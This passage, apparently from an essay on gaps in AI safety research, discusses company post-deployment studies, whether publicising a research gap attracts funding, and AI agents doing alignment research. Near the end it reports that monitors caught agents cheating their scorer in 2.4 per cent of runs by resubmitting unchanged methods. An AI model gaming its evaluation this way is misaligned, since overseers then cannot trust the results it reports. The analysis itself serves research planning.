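Strauss and colleagues found that 4 per cent of companies' generative AI papers dealt with the study's eight post-deployment topics. The data end in March 2025, and companies have published several studies of real use since then. Later that year, OpenAI released a study of how people use ChatGPT, which sorted conversations by topic and purpose. Anthropic has continued its Economic Index, which tracks the kinds of work people do with its model Claude, and has examined the values Claude expresses in real conversations.

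These studies make it harder to say that companies publish nothing about what happens after release. But they mostly describe use, while Strauss and colleagues asked about harm. The fact that many people ask a chatbot about their health doesn't show how often it gives them dangerous advice, or whether they follow it. To find out, a researcher would have to check the answers and then learn what the users did next.

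The studies also leave out some users. Strauss and colleagues pointed out that Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations without exposing private details, covered only people who used the company's own app, not businesses that build products on Claude.

Repeating the original keyword search would not show whether the gap has closed. The search could miss a general study of how people use ChatGPT, because such a study might contain none of the keywords. It would pick up Google DeepMind's *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, which is about a way of training models, because "sycophancy" is one of the terms for effects on behaviour. It would also count Anthropic's announcement of Petri towards disclosure and auditing, although Petri tests models in simulated conversations rather than with real users.

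Two such items could make a visible difference, because the original search found only six company papers on behaviour and seven on disclosure and auditing. The 4 per cent could therefore rise without any new research on users, or stay the same while companies published a great deal about them, so someone would have to read the papers to find out whether research on users had grown.

Strauss and colleagues also found almost no research on moderation and filtering, but the staff estimates cast doubt on this. Arb Research estimates that at least 100 people work on safeguards, and most of the big companies fund this work. The gap may be more in what companies publish than in what they do.

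Access to company records has improved in at least one case. After the July attack, OpenAI gave investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of what its agents had done. Strauss and colleagues want companies to share this kind of detailed record. But OpenAI decided whom to invite and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR also acknowledges that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. The transcripts also came from an internal test, so they don't show how the public uses AI.

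### Whether publicising a gap closes it

People who publish gap analyses hope that funders will respond to them. Delaney and colleagues and Strauss and colleagues identified gaps and made recommendations, but neither study measured whether funders responded. Later growth in research on a topic is weak evidence that publicizing the gap caused it.

Delaney and colleagues included model organisms, but not control, in their list of topics likely to need outside help. Work on both grew, and the 2025 review lists more outputs on control than on emergent misalignment. If the list had directed funders' money, model organisms should have grown faster than control. The comparison is crude, because the two categories differ in breadth and the report publicised both shortages.

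Gaps can also close for other reasons. Work on emergent misalignment grew quickly after researchers published a surprising result that others could reproduce and extend. Research on interacting agents became more practical once there were capable agents to study. Laws can close gaps too, as they partly did when OpenAI put manipulation back into its published documents.

Coefficient Giving is a more promising place to look for an effect, because it paid for the 2025 review and also funds work on emergent misalignment and tools for multi-agent safety. But the order of events matters, since a funder may commission a survey to choose its grants or use one to describe a field it already supports. A funding call that cites a gap analysis would be similarly ambiguous, because the funder might have chosen the topic before looking for a citation.

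A fair test would need a comparison group. Suppose analysts found 20 topics with similarly little research, picked ten at random and publicised only those. If the publicised topics had 30 new grants two years later and the others had 12, publicity would probably explain much of the difference. But this test would require keeping quiet about ten real gaps for two years, which many researchers would refuse to do. An easier but weaker method would be to ask grant-makers, before a gap analysis comes out, which topics they plan to fund, and then see what they changed.

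Too much publicity could also cause trouble. If five funders read the same report and each decided to support ten researchers on multi-agent safety, they would be trying to add 50 people to a field of about 20, which might not have enough experienced people to supervise them. Each funder's decision might have been sensible if no others had acted, so funders need to know each other's plans as well as the size of the gap.

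### When AI systems do the research

Gap analyses have mostly assumed that people do the research, and have measured it by papers, staff or years of work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that these measures will stay useful. In this work, which is connected with Anthropic, AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception, sycophancy, social bias and leaks of private information.

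For each kind of failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read about earlier methods, proposed a new one, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes, and sent the result to a separate program to be scored. It then tried again, and could build on the other agents' findings. The program rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The researchers also withheld one test for each kind of failure from the agents. The model trained with the leading method scored better than the untrained model on all ten of these tests.

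For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method outperformed the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

Chen and colleagues rightly say that this is not a direct comparison. The agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores, while the people got one attempt. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150, so some of its lead is probably luck. The scoring made it difficult to do well in a single attempt, because an idea had to improve every test for a failure or it scored zero overall. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's abilities.

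The difference in cost matters more for gap analysis. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours. The $960 leaves out the training hardware and the time people spent building the system and checking the tests, so the full saving is smaller. Even so, a funder could now have agents try well over a hundred methods on a measurable failure in less time than it takes to hire a researcher.

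Counting papers would be a poor way to measure this work. The agents wrote a short paper for every method before trying it, about 1,500 for the ten failures, which is nearly twenty times as many as Delaney and colleagues found from three companies. Including those papers would make it seem that sycophancy and deception had more than enough research, while including only the published study would give a single paper for all ten failures. Counting staff could miss the agents' work altogether, because Arb Research's figures for the share of company employees who work on safety explicitly exclude AI systems and would stay the same if agents took over most of the experiments.

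Automation may also change which gaps last. Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had public tests, because the agents needed a score they could try to raise. Sycophancy has such a score, but nobody has a comparable one for whether AI is concentrating power or making work worse. Automated research could therefore widen the gap in research between risks that are easy to measure and those that aren't. It could also free people to work on the risks that are harder to measure, if their employers and funders let them switch.

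More research on the measurable failures doesn't necessarily solve them. Most of the models the agents trained were small, though the best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Monitors caught cheating in 2.4 per cent of the runs, including attempts to resubmit an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and they may have missed other cases.

The danger is greater for questions where no test can settle whether an answer is right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on such questions could look convincing and still contain critical errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. If AI agents wrote a thousand papers on multi-agent safety within weeks, a gap analysis would show the topic as well covered. But if those papers all shared the same mistaken assumption, the risk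 would be as poorly understood as before, and the next funder would see a crowded field and put its money elsewhere.
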